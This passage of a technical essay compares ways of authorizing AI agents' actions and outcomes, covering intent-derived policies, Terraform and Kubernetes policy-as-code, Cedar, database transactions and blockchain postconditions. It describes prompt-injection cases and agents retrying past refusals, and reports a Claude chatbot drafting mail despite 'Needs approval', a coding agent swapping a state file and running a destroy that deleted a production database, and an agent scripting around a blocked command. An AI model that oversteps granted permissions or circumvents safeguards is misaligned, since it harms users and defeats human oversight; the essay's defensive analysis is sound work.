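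|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | 1.0% (39.9% undefended) | little or none |
| Progent | ASB | 3.9% (70.3% undefended) | little or none |
| IBAC, strict setting | AgentDojo | 0 of 240 | 33.3% completed |
| IBAC, permissive setting | AgentDojo | 3 of 240 | 65.8% completed |
| Sapien | AgentDojo | 4.8–6.8% | 1–5 fewer of 97 completed |
| Sapien | Toolathlon | 35.4% | success rate within 4% of undefended |

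The rows aren't directly comparable. Shi and colleagues measured how often planted instructions misled a working agent into a harmful action. Tiffany and colleagues assumed the attacker already controlled the agent completely, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. Under that assumption, every attack succeeds against an agent with no policy.

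Sapien's two rows can be compared, although the models tested differ. They show that knowing the user's request helps a great deal in ruling out irrelevant tools but much less in preventing misuse of relevant ones. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool unrelated to the user's task, so even a simple list of permitted tools, generated from the request, blocked 83% to 87% of the attacks. In Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks across 32 applications, the attacks use the same tools as the task. The simple list blocked only 32% of those attacks, and Sapien blocked 65%.

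Sapien's precision also takes time. On Toolathlon it spent 148 seconds per task generating the policy, and the average task took 679 seconds rather than 548. Policies also need to fit the domain they are used in. *ActGov* (2026) refines its policies on sets of training tasks and reports a task success rate of 0.767 with no defence, 0.600 with a policy from the same domain, and 0.100 with one from a different domain.

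### How far products have followed

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that let permissions differ between users, and tries out five commercial agents. Seven of the 21 systems predict a policy from the user's request or other context. No system fully achieves low user effort, formally defined policies and deterministic enforcement all at once. Only six systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

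The commercial agents mostly asked the user for permission. Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and Codex all did this at least some of the time, and when they didn't, they tended to let a language model decide. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser.

The Claude chatbot came closest to acting on inferred intent. It sometimes created an email draft without asking, even though the user had selected the setting "Needs approval". When Michael and Roesner asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. Research systems at least write the inferred permission down as a rule before the agent acts, so someone can inspect it.

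### The systems still check actions

Most of the systems above don't perform an outcome check. They use the request to choose a set of rules, and then apply those rules to each tool call. The invoice shows what this leaves out:

| Call | Verdict from the permission records |
|---|---|
| Transfer €4,200 to the account in the forged email | refused |
| Transfer €4,200 to Acme's registered account | allowed |
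| The same transfer again, after a lost reply | allowed, unless the engine counts uses |
| Mark invoice 4711 as paid | allowed, whatever else the database then changes |

Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge that intent constrains "which actions run, not what flows through the allowed ones". Sapien remembers earlier calls, which makes it a more capable version of the history-based monitors that Schneider analysed. Like those monitors, it can't make the agent pay the invoice, a limit that Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge.

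Since the permissions an agent needs depend on its plan as well as its goal, Zhou and Zhang suggest looking for a plan that fits the permissions the agent already has. In slightly altered notation, they look for

*π* ∈ Π(*g*) such that *N*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

where Π(*g*) is the set of plans that achieve the goal *g* well enough, *N*(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* needs, and *G* is the set the principal has granted. A policy generator works in the opposite direction. It has to guess which plans the agent might reasonably follow and set *G* to suit them. If the agent then finds another acceptable route, the policy blocks it. Some of Sapien's failures were of this kind, because the generator had left out a tool the agent needed for reading. In another, the policy expected the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". The principal no longer has to list the agent's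 steps in advance, but a language model now has to do it instead.

A few systems come closer to judging results. Zhu and Wang's certificates limit the type and extent of a change. Before a risky deletion, their system calculates the impact and ties the approval to it. Zhou and Zhang mention VeriSafe Agent, which checks the screen state that an action in a mobile app should lead to. They also propose **effect contracts**, which would state what each tool may read, send and change, so an engine could compare a call's possible effects with the approved policy.

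Such a comparison could catch errors introduced between the policy and its enforcement. In Zhou and Zhang's example, the user lets the agent send a summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential with only the permission "may send mail". The mail service correctly accepts the credential and sends a message to Bob.

### Where the derived rules come under strain

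Suppose Acme has two open invoices, for €4,200 and €1,150, and the manager writes only "pay the Acme invoice". Sapien's example policy would accept either, because both amounts appear in the list. Tiffany and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an inbox contains emails from two people named Bob. A request to "reply to Bob" then permits a reply to either, even if one is an attacker.

The IBAC project lets an organization choose how broadly the parser interprets requests. Its strict setting grants only what the user explicitly named, which explains the low completion rate in the table. The project expects that rate to rise to about 80% if users approve the missing permissions. All three successful attacks under the permissive setting used broad grants, such as permission to email anyone.

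When a request is ambiguous, the agent should probably ask the user what they meant. Zhu and Wang's system doesn't treat an ambiguous request as permission to act immediately. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) argue that extra reasoning can't settle a question that the request left open. They suggest testing how much the set of permitted actions changes when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. Their paper is conceptual and has no measurements yet, but this would be a good test for any parser.

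Asking also helps with entitlement, which is part of premise B. Omnigent requires a person to approve the policy, while Conseca makes approval optional. Sapien uses its policies without human review, so the principal has approved the request but not the rules that stand in for it.

Partway through the task, the agent opens the invoice and finds a scanned image, which it can't read without a text-recognition tool that no record covers. In Progent, a language model may propose a new policy after each tool result. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy permits anything the old one didn't. Progent applies restrictions automatically, but added permissions need approval. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo added permissions, so a person would rarely have to decide. The 1.0% attack rate in the table assumes a careless user who approves everything.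 When a person reviewed the policies, the rate fell to zero.

Sapien can leave part of the policy undecided when the request points to further instructions. For "Do the tasks on my TODO list", it first allows the agent only to fetch the list, then generates rules for the tasks on it. Steps the policy didn't anticipate are harder to handle, because Sapien reports a refusal to the agent rather than to the user. On Toolathlon, agents got past 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed. Many of those refusals blocked the task's central step, such as sending the email, which the agent had no other way to do.

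The usual defence against hostile text is to keep it away from the parser. The IBAC parser receives only the user's message and address book. Conseca treats somewhat more text as trusted, including file names and email addresses, and Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address could contain hidden instructions. Isolation also fails when the user delegates to a document. If the manager writes "pay whatever the attached letter says", the letter becomes part of the request, including anything a forger has added to it.

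*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) describes a finer-grained system, IntentCap, in which the user's request, workflow instructions, tool descriptions and runtime environment can each set only their own parts of a permission. An agent could then use facts from a document without letting the document determine who gets paid.

Auth0's example shows what goes wrong without a trusted input. An attacker appends "forward all CRM contacts" to the user's request to schedule a meeting. The planning step that writes the permission records reads the same text, so it might well include the export. Auth0 answers that the engine checks every call, however the records were created. That doesn't help if the records already permit what the attacker wants, because, as Tiffany and colleagues observe, a policy that an adversary controls is equivalent to no policy.

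Keeping the generator clean isn't enough either. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that a hijacked agent could predict Conseca's rules and assemble a harmful result from steps that each look innocent. This is the same problem of combinations that makes Sapien's memory important.

An allowed call can have an unintended effect. If a database trigger adds a stray notification when invoice 4711 is marked as paid, the call that marked it still matches its record exactly, so the engine allows it. Tiffany and colleagues assume that tools behave as documented, but the documentation may not mention such a trigger. Tools also change. Zhou and Zhang note that a tool may start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same.

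In Sapien's tests, more than 80% of the attacks that got through on each benchmark depended on the meaning of the content, usually text the agent wrote. In one Toolathlon task, the user asks for a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker's goal is to turn a rejection into "strong hire". The agent would still use the correct tool and file, and only the text would be wrong. Sapien can send another language model a narrow question about the text, but the security test assumed that an attacker could fool that model too.

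### Giving the agent less to misuse

In *The Agent Access Model*, Cloudflare's Silverlock argues that it would be better to shrink the agent's capabilities, so that there is less to judge, rather than try to make each access decision smarter, as much current work does. Silverlock would use inferred intent at most as a sign of risk, because an attacker can influence it through the same text that influences the agent.

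In this model, a person writes a template for each kind of task in advance. When a run starts, the system grants only what the template, the principal's own authority and the resource owner's policy all allow. These permissions can shrink during the run but never grow. A mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes some of them just before the agent receives protected data.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and can initially contact the processor's support desk. Before the agent receives the report, the system cuts off its access to the processor and the support desk, leaving only the two ledgers and a summary in a fixed format with no free text. An instruction planted in a ledger then tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The attempt fails because the agent can no longer reach the support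 desk, so no component has to infer anyone's intent.

Defenders of intent checks can reasonably reply that removing tools makes an agent less flexible. Sinha and Zaharia say their agent's tool for granting access has to stay because other jobs need it. This is a good argument against removing the tool permanently, but Silverlock's templates would remove it only for the task at hand. Sapien provides stronger evidence. In one AgentDojo task, the simple tool list withheld email entirely to prevent a leak, and the task failed because it required a reply. Sapien allowed a reply, but only to the original sender.

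The two camps overlap, since a task template is also a declared purpose and Silverlock accepts that a reasoning system could judge actions within the smaller set of capabilities. They differ mainly over who translates the purpose into permissions, and when. For repeated work, such as paying invoices, a person can do this once and carefully. The template could fix the supplier register as the only source of bank details and leave just the invoice number and amount to fill in. A general assistant that gets a new sort of request every hour has no such template, so a parser may be the only practical option.

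The ratchet could also stop the agent from uploading a scanned invoice to a free text-recognition website, since it can block outside destinations before the agent sees the bank details. The agent would then need a newly authorized task to have an outside service read the scan, and Silverlock concedes that broad restrictions will prevent harmless work. The model doesn't stop leaks through an approved destination. Like the intent-based systems, it also authorizes the update to invoice 4711 without checking the resulting changes against an approved set, so the stray notification would still go out.

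## Policy-as-code that judges a planned configuration

Cloud infrastructure software routinely works out what will change before changing anything. With **declarative configuration**, an engineer or an AI agent describes the resources needed, such as a server, a database and a private network, in a file instead of issuing the commands that create them. A tool then compares the description with what already exists and computes the necessary changes. HashiCorp's Terraform is one of the best-known tools for this.

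Policy-as-code automatically checks these files and changes against rules written as programs. A rule can reject a bad result before it exists, however the author arrived at it. If an agent rewrites the file forty times, only the version it submits is checked. This is close to what supporters of authorizing outcomes want for agents in general.

Policy-as-code is also probably the most widely deployed outcome check, though firm figures are hard to find. HashiCorp's *Introducing tfpolicy* calls it a foundational component of modern infrastructure operations but gives no user numbers. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on clusters of machines, is better evidence because it has such checks switched on by default. The method suits infrastructure because an outcome check needs a formal description of the wanted result and a forecast of the changes, and engineers there already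 produce both. An agent that pays invoices has no planning tool to produce such a forecast.

### From plan to apply

Terraform keeps a **state file**, a record of the real objects it manages. The command `terraform plan` looks up each recorded object at the cloud provider, compares the results with the configuration, and lists what Terraform would create, update or delete. This step changes nothing, as HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains. A policy engine can then evaluate the plan. If the plan passes and any required reviewer approves, `terraform apply` carries out the changes.

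By default, `apply` computes a fresh plan and asks the user to confirm it, unless the user has told it to skip approval. The fresh plan may differ from the one a reviewer saw earlier if someone has changed the infrastructure since. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes how to avoid this by saving the plan to a file and having Terraform apply exactly those changes. A saved plan that a reviewer has accepted works much like the approved outcome for invoice 4711.

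HashiCorp's hosted service, HCP Terraform, supports three policy frameworks. Sentinel has its own policy language. Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose engine with a language called Rego. Terraform policy, which HashiCorp released as a public beta in 2026, uses the same language as Terraform configurations.

Suppose a company wants no server open to the whole internet. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a security group lists the network addresses that may connect to a server, and the range 0.0.0.0/0 covers every IPv4 address, the older and still common type. In words, the rule is "reject the plan if any security group would accept connections from 0.0.0.0/0 after the change". In Rego, adapted from an example in HashiCorp's *Defining OPA Policies*, it looks like this:

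```
deny contains r.address if {
    some r in input.plan.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_security_group"
    some rule in r.change.after.ingress
    "0.0.0.0/0" in rule.cidr_blocks
}
```

Here `after` holds the planned settings, so the rule checks the security group as it would be after the change. The rule lists the security groups that violate it, and HCP Terraform treats an empty list as a pass.

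A rule like this is an invariant rather than a full description of the approved outcome. It forbids one feature of the result and allows everything else, including side effects. A reviewer can catch side effects by reading the plan, which lists every change Terraform would make to the objects it manages.

Judging the whole plan also helps catch dangerous combinations of edits. One edit might open a server to the internet, and another, a week later, might attach a disk of customer records to it. A check of each edit alone could accept both. The planned configuration contains the server's existing settings along with the new disk, so a rule can reject the combination without a record of earlier edits. HashiCorp's *Compare policy frameworks* explains that Terraform policy has a built-in function for looking up related objects, whereas Sentinel and OPA rules need custom matching code.

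But the plan covers only one configuration. HashiCorp advises splitting very large configurations into smaller ones, and its guidance on AI agents recommends giving each agent its own workspace and state file so that a mistake can't spread. If the public server is in one workspace and the disk is in another, neither plan shows the dangerous combination. A rule can look up some information outside the plan, but its author has to know that the information matters.

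Under the same guidance, the agent proposes changes and the platform accepts or rejects them. Violating a mandatory rule stops the run, and an agent without override permission can't get past it. Violating an advisory rule only produces a warning. HashiCorp sells this platform, but the design is sound as long as the agent has no other route to the cloud. In HashiCorp's design the agent never holds cloud credentials, whereas the PocketOS agent did.

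### Desired objects in Kubernetes

A Kubernetes user submits an object that describes what should exist, such as three running copies of a web server. The cluster's API server authenticates the user and checks whether they are authorized to take the requested action. It then checks the object that would result, in a step called **admission control**, before storing it.

Kubernetes divides admission control into two phases. In the first, controllers may alter the object, much as Ligatti and colleagues' editing monitor alters a program's actions. One such controller makes the cluster fetch a program's files afresh every time it starts, so that nobody can run a private program just because a copy is already on the machine. In the second phase, controllers accept or reject the object. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* gives a rule that limits a program to five copies:

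`object.spec.replicas <= 5`

An administrator can apply this rule to test environments only, and can choose whether a violation blocks the request, triggers a warning or is only recorded in the audit log. Rules can also compare the new object with the old one. If an error prevents a rule from being evaluated, the default is to refuse the request.

Admission control does not check requests that only read data. An agent could read every password stored in the cluster if its permissions allowed that. This is the gap in premise D that the salary files illustrated, and here ordinary authorization has to cover it.

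Once Kubernetes has stored the object, programs called controllers repeatedly compare the actual state with the desired state and act to reduce the difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this process, known as reconciliation, to a thermostat. If a machine running one copy of the web server fails, a controller starts another copy without a new request from the user. Approving an object therefore means approving a standing instruction. The cluster may never reach a stable state, and the desired state may be impossible to reach, for example because no machine has room for the third copy.

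Controllers normally make changes through the same API server, so rules can cover their requests too. But a rule runs only when a request creates, changes or deletes something, so it doesn't remove objects that Kubernetes stored before the rule existed.

The rules are usually stored as objects in the cluster too, so anyone with enough permissions can delete them. An agent with administrator credentials could remove a rule and then do what it forbade. Kubernetes didn't apply these rules to changes to the rules themselves, because a faulty one could have blocked its own repair. A Kubernetes release note (2026) describes an experimental remedy in version 1.36, in which the API server loads some rules from files on disk, and these can forbid deleting the others. Nobody can remove the rules loaded from files through the API, but an administrator can repair a faulty one by editing its file.

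### Cedar and the proof of request policies

The term "policy-as-code" also covers action checks, which are rules about single requests. Cedar, an open-source language from AWS, is a prominent example for agents. A Cedar policy defines who may perform which action on which resource, and under what conditions. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore, whose policy feature became generally available in March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts and evaluates each of the agent's tool calls before letting it through. Administrators can describe a rule in ordinary language, and a language model translates it into Cedar.

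Whether a rule judges actions or outcomes depends more on the information it receives than on the language it is written in, since OPA can evaluate either a request or a Terraform plan. A Kubernetes request contains the whole desired object, whereas a call to a refund tool contains an amount and an order number, and its effects depend on what the tool does with them.

Cedar's main advantage is that software can prove things about its policies. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a compiler that turns policies into logical formulas for a solver. To compare policy sets *P*₁ and *P*₂, the solver looks for a request *r* and application data *d* such that

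*P*₁ allows (*r*, *d*) and *P*₂ does not.

If no such pair exists, *P*₁ is no more permissive than *P*₂. If none exists in the other direction either, the two sets authorize exactly the same requests. *Cedar* (2024) reports that the encoding is decidable, sound and complete, so the method doesn't miss differences or report false ones. Cedar's designers made this possible by leaving loops and stored state out of the language.

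AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two problems that policy analysis can find. In the first, a policy lets an agent apply bulk discounts to orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An administrator then narrows the exception to limited-edition orders above 200 items. The new policy would allow a discount on 73 limited-edition items, which the old one refused, even though the extra condition looks like a tighter rule. The analysis detects that the new version is more permissive. It can also find a permission that can never apply because it requires a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers.

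These proofs concern which requests a policy allows, not what the tools do. For example, a proof that no transfer can exceed €5,000 doesn't rule out the duplicate payment. The policy may also depend on information from the agent. In one of AWS's examples, a rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, but it takes the order date from the agent's tool call. If the agent supplies too recent a date, the rule won't stop a late refund, so the refund tool would have to check the date itself.

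InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a later AWS language whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier calls. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can use only the history of a defined session. Such a rule could refuse a second transfer within the session, but like Sapien's policies, it still evaluates calls rather than the changes they cause.

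### What a plan can miss

A plan can't include values that don't exist yet. When Terraform creates an object, the cloud provider may assign its identifier or network port only when the plan is applied, so the plan marks the value "(known after apply)". In HCP Terraform, Sentinel and OPA run only at the planning stage, so they can't check the final value.

For this reason, HashiCorp added post-deployment checks to Terraform policy. *Terraform policy* explains that HCP Terraform evaluates each rule once the values that rule needs are available, which may be after the infrastructure has changed. HCP Terraform then notifies the team of any violation, but it doesn't undo the change, so a person has to fix the configuration and deploy it again. This can usually correct a wrong port, but it can't reverse a connection that an outsider has already made through that port.

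A plan can also pass every rule and still fail when it is applied. John points out in *The Terraform Plan Validation Gap That Caused a Production Outage* that a plan shows how two configurations differ but doesn't establish that the provider will accept the new one. The provider might refuse a new object because the account has reached a quota, for example. This is most dangerous when Terraform can't modify an object in place and has to delete it before creating its replacement. If the provider then rejects the replacement, neither object exists, and Terraform doesn't automatically restore the old one. The acceptable outcomes were a complete replacement or no change, and the policy check can't guarantee that one of them will happen.

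Engineers can reduce the risk with a rule that sends forced replacements, which the plan marks, to a person for review. Terraform can also create the new object before destroying the old one where the provider allows both to exist at once. John proposes a shared library of rules based on providers' known limits, partly generated from AWS's published descriptions of its interfaces. Those descriptions don't include every limit, so people would still have to add some by hand.

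Rules also cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. The Rego rule above rejects 0.0.0.0/0, but a configuration could admit the same addresses as two ranges, 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1. It could also open the server to IPv6 addresses, which are in a different attribute. The version in HashiCorp's *resource_policy* appears to have another gap. It compares whole lists of addresses, so a list containing both an office network and 0.0.0.0/0 would probably pass. An agent that keeps revising its configuration until the check succeeds could end up with one of these variants without intending to evade the rule.

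Terraform policy rules apply to creation and updates by default but not to deletion, which is an especially important omission. An author who wants to check deletions has to specify that explicitly.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

A plan also depends on the record of what exists, which can be outdated or incomplete. Kubernetes controllers work from a local copy of the cluster's state that can be out of date. Kubernetes (2026) describes a safeguard in version 1.36 that makes four controllers wait if their copy is older than their own last change. Terraform normally refreshes its record, the state file, before planning, but it can refresh only the objects listed there. If the file is empty, Terraform plans to build everything from scratch.

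*How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes the night of 26 February 2026 at DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was moving another website to AWS with the help of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The trouble began when he added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

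Grigorev started the deployment from a new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform planned to create infrastructure that already existed. He recalled in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan listed about a hundred new objects when he expected five or six. The agent was running without permission prompts and had already begun to apply the plan. Grigorev stopped the run, but by then Terraform had created some duplicates.

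Grigorev asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, copied it to the new one, and told the agent it could use the archive for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform.

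The agent then proposed finishing the cleanup with `terraform destroy`, which deletes every resource listed in the state file. It argued that this would be cleaner, since Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev found that reasonable and let it go ahead. At about 11 pm the command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform.

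The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. AWS restored the data 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the empty state file didn't list the production database, so destroying everything in it would not have affected production. The deletion required the later swap, after which the state file described production accurately enough for Terraform to find and delete it. The error was believing that the file listed only duplicates.

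Several checks would have applied at different points:

| Check | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Rule against servers open to the internet | none |
| Terraform policy rule with default settings | none, because it ignores deletions |
| Shared state file in central storage | no duplicates, so no cleanup |
| Person reads the destroy plan first | database and network appear in the list |
| Rule against deleting databases | run stops before any deletion |
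| Deletion protection in AWS | database survives, other parts may not |

The rule against deleting databases is the policy-as-code answer, and it is short:

```
deny contains r.address if {
    some r in input.plan.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_db_instance"
    "delete" in r.change.actions
}
```

The policy would have worked only if Grigorev had run Terraform through a platform that enforced it, which he hadn't. It would also have blocked the removal of a duplicate database, so a person would have had to approve that separately, which seems a minor inconvenience.

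A ban on the command `terraform destroy` would have been weaker because, as HashiCorp notes, removing every object from the configuration and running `apply` has the same effect. The rule above catches both methods because it examines the planned deletions. But it doesn't catch an agent that bypasses Terraform, and this agent had been deleting objects through AWS's own tool shortly before. Deletion protection in AWS also covers deletions made that way, but someone with sufficient permissions can turn it off from the command line.

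Grigorev adopted several of these measures. He moved the state file to central storage, turned on deletion protection, and set up backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan himself. In the interview, he said that for anything serious an agent should have no access to production. He mentioned a post about a coding agent that wrote a Python script to do the same thing as a deletion command its user had blocked. He put the new website in its own Terraform project but kept it in the same AWS account, because he considered a second account too much overhead for one person.

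## Conditions attached to transactions: databases, smart contracts and payments

Terraform can delete an old object and then fail to create its replacement. Databases avoid such half-finished results with a **transaction**, a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards as a whole.

Suppose an accounting program records the payment of invoice 4711. It opens a transaction, changes the invoice's status to "paid", and adds €4,200 to the ledger. Until the program commits, other users normally see the old data. If the program crashes or cancels the transaction before then, the database discards both changes. Before confirming a commit, the database writes the changes to a log on disk, so after a power cut it can restore the committed transactions and drop the unfinished ones.

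A database can therefore enforce "both changes or neither", which a halting monitor can't. But this works only for records the database controls. If the agent has already told the bank to send the money, rolling back the ledger entry doesn't return the money. Programmers partly work around this by attaching an identifier to the payment request. If the bank's service receives the same identifier again, it returns the first result without paying again. That would prevent the duplicate transfer after a lost reply if the identifier comes from something stable, such as the invoice number. An agent that makes up a new identifier for each attempt would still pay twice.

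### Conditions that a database checks

An **integrity constraint** is a condition on stored data that the database enforces. One constraint might require every payment to be above zero. Another might require each invoice number to appear at most once in the payments table, so the database rejects a second payment record for invoice 4711, whichever agent or employee submits it. This constraint would also block a legitimate second instalment, so the designer has to know whether the company pays in instalments.

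Some conditions are false partway through a correct task. In double-entry bookkeeping, paying the supplier takes two entries, −4,200 for the bank account and +4,200 for the debt to the supplier. The rule is that the entries *e*₁ to *e*ₙ of each transaction add up to zero:

*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ = 0

After the first entry the sum is −4,200. A database that tested the rule at that point would block every payment, so it has to wait until the program requests a commit. Database designers call such a rule a deferred constraint. It solves the same problem that the editing monitor solved for the purchase of photographs.

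Constraints judge the result whoever produced it and however they got there but, like postconditions, they miss whatever their author left out.

A **version check** deals with a different risk, that the data has changed since the agent read it. Each record has a version number that increases with every change. If the agent read version 7 of the invoice, the program writes:

```
UPDATE invoices
SET status = 'paid', version = 8
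WHERE id = 4711 AND version = 7;
```

If a colleague has meanwhile corrected the amount to €3,900, the record is at version 8 and the command changes nothing. The program then has to detect this and start again. The alternative is to lock the record while the agent works, but an agent may take minutes between reading and writing, and nobody else could edit the invoice during that time.

A version check detects changes only in the records it covers. Suppose the company's account holds €5,000, and two agents each read that balance and approve a different invoice for €4,200. Neither invoice has changed, so both checks succeed, and the company has promised €8,400. Including the balance in the check would catch this. A version check also misses a withdrawn approval if the records stay the same.

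### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

Clark and Wilson turned commercial practice of this kind into a security model in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems were built mainly to keep secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records.

In their model, users can't alter important data directly. They can only run certified procedures on it, and a list states which user may run which procedure on which data. A procedure for paying invoices might take an invoice number, refuse if the invoice is already paid, look up the supplier's account in the register, and make both ledger entries. Separate verification procedures test whether the data as a whole is valid, for example whether the books balance. The guarantee is a proof by induction. Let *V* be the test of validity and *s*₀ the starting state:

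if *V*(*s*₀) holds, and *V*(*s*) implies *V*(*T*(*s*)) for every certified procedure *T*, then *V* holds after any sequence of certified procedures

In this model, contrary to premise A, checking actions one by one can secure the result for whatever *V* covers, because each procedure preserves validity regardless of what ran before. The monitor doesn't need to remember the agent's history or forecast its plan. However, someone has to certify every procedure in advance, which is hard work. The model doesn't cover an agent that writes its own database commands.

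Two further rules from the 1987 model suit AI agents well. A procedure that accepts outside input must either turn it into valid data or reject it, so an emailed invoice can't become a payment record just because an agent read it. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it, so an agent couldn't write a payment routine, approve it and then use it.

Valid data can still describe the wrong outcome. If the agent pays a different supplier's genuine invoice, the books still balance. *Commercial Security*, a short University of Cambridge account of the model, explains that the data represents part of the business, so people can check it by counting the stock or the cash. This check happens after the transaction, and it finds missing money more easily than money paid to the wrong creditor.

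### Limits on what a transaction may move

Whoever runs the database sets the conditions described so far. On some blockchains, the user can attach conditions to a single transaction. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a **smart contract** is a program stored on it that can hold and transfer assets. Someone who calls a contract often can't read its code, much as the finance manager can't predict an agent's steps.

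Stacks' *Post-Conditions* describes how users of the Stacks blockchain can attach statements to a transaction about which assets it may move. The network aborts the transaction if the statements turn out to be false. In Stacks' example, a user donates 5 STX, the network's own currency, to a contract that ignores the amount and tries to take 100. The network runs the contract, compares the proposed transfers with the user's statement, and cancels them because they don't match. The user doesn't need to know anything about the contract's code.

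Hiro, which makes developer tools for Stacks, describes two modes for transfers that the user didn't mention. "Allow" lets them through, and "deny" makes the transaction fail. Deny mode enforces the clause "and change nothing else", which is hard to verify in an office but easy on Stacks because the network records every asset transfer. If the amount is uncertain, a user can give a range, such as between 0 and 1 STX.

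These are postconditions only in a limited sense. Stacks warns that they "only verify that assets are sent, not received" and can't guarantee who ends up with them. A user who buys a token can require the exchange's contract to send 3,000 units, but not to send them to the user. The conditions at first covered only transfers, but Stacks has since extended them to staking, in which a user locks up currency, so that a contract can't unexpectedly change the user's staking position.

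### A swap with a minimum result

Exchanges on other blockchains usually let the user set a minimum amount to receive. Suppose a user sells 1 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for a token worth about a dollar. The exchange quotes 3,000 units, and the user accepts a tolerance of 0.5% because the price may move before the transaction goes through. The minimum is then

3,000 × (1 − 0.005) = 2,985

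If the swap would return less, the contract cancels it and the user keeps the ETH, minus a network fee.

A hostile trader can exploit the 15 units in between. Many exchanges trade from a pool of two assets and set the price by a formula that keeps the product of the two amounts constant. Take a pool with 100 ETH and 303,000 units, and ignore trading fees for the moment. The trader sees the user's pending transaction and places one trade before it and one after it:

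| Step | ETH in pool | Units in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 303,000 | |
| Trader sells 0.252 ETH | 100.252 | 302,238 | trader receives 762 |
| User sells 1 ETH | 101.252 | 299,253 | user receives 2,985 |
| Trader buys back 0.252 ETH | 101 | 300,000 | trader pays 747 |

The trader ends with the same amount of ETH and 15 more units. A 0.3% trading fee would cost about 4.5 units over the two trades, leaving a profit of about 10.5. In a pool ten times as deep, the trader would need trades ten times as large to move the price as far. The fees would then be about 45 units, and the attack would lose money.

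The check worked correctly, since the user had accepted any result from 2,985 upwards. When someone else profits from a worse result, though, the user tends to get the worst one they would accept. A tolerance of 0.1% would limit the loss to 3 units, but ordinary price movements would cancel more of the user's swaps.

### Signing a result and leaving the route open

In an ordinary swap, the user still signs a call to a particular exchange. With an **intent-based order**, the user signs only the result, for example "sell 1 ETH, receive at least 2,985 units at this address, before 14:00". Specialist trading firms called solvers then compete to carry it out. A solver may use one exchange or several, match the order with someone else's, or supply the tokens from its own stock.

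CoW Protocol collects orders into batches, and solvers propose ways to settle each batch. Its contract checks that every user gets at least the minimum they signed for, and records how much of each order has been filled so that nobody can execute the same order twice. UniswapX uses an auction in which the price falls gradually, for example from 3,005 units to 2,985, and the first solver to accept the current price gets the order. The contract completes the trade only if the solver delivers that amount in the same transaction.

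This comes closer than anything so far to authorizing an outcome and leaving the route to someone else. The solver doesn't need to be trustworthy for the minimum to hold, but whether the user gets more depends on competition. The contract can't check whether a better price was available, so CoW Protocol also has rules against unfair execution and requires solvers to post a deposit they can lose.

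The evidence on prices is moderately encouraging. *Quantifying Price Improvement in Order Flow Auctions* (Bachu, Wan and Moallemi, 2024) found that adding auctions to leading trading interfaces improved prices by an average of 0.04% to 0.05%, mainly through extra competition for large swaps. On the 3,000-unit swap, that would be 1.2 to 1.5 units.

Competition may stay limited, however. Chitra, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) model these markets in *An Analysis of Intent-Based Markets* and find that the costs of taking part keep many solvers out. If solvers also interfere with each other's search for prices, users may even do better with only a few of them. In practice, a few trading firms handle much of the volume. Users then depend on those firms to keep bidding against each other, and only the signed minimum is guaranteed.

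Orders that cross from one blockchain to another lose the guarantee that all transfers are cancelled if a condition fails, because neither chain can cancel a transfer on the other. ERC-7683, a standard that Uniswap Labs and Across proposed in 2024, gives such orders a common format. Typically the user deposits tokens on the first chain, a solver pays the user on the second, and the solver then claims the deposit by proving the payment. The standard leaves the method of proof to each system, so the user's protection depends on that method as well as on the signed order.

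### What a buyer signs before an agent goes shopping

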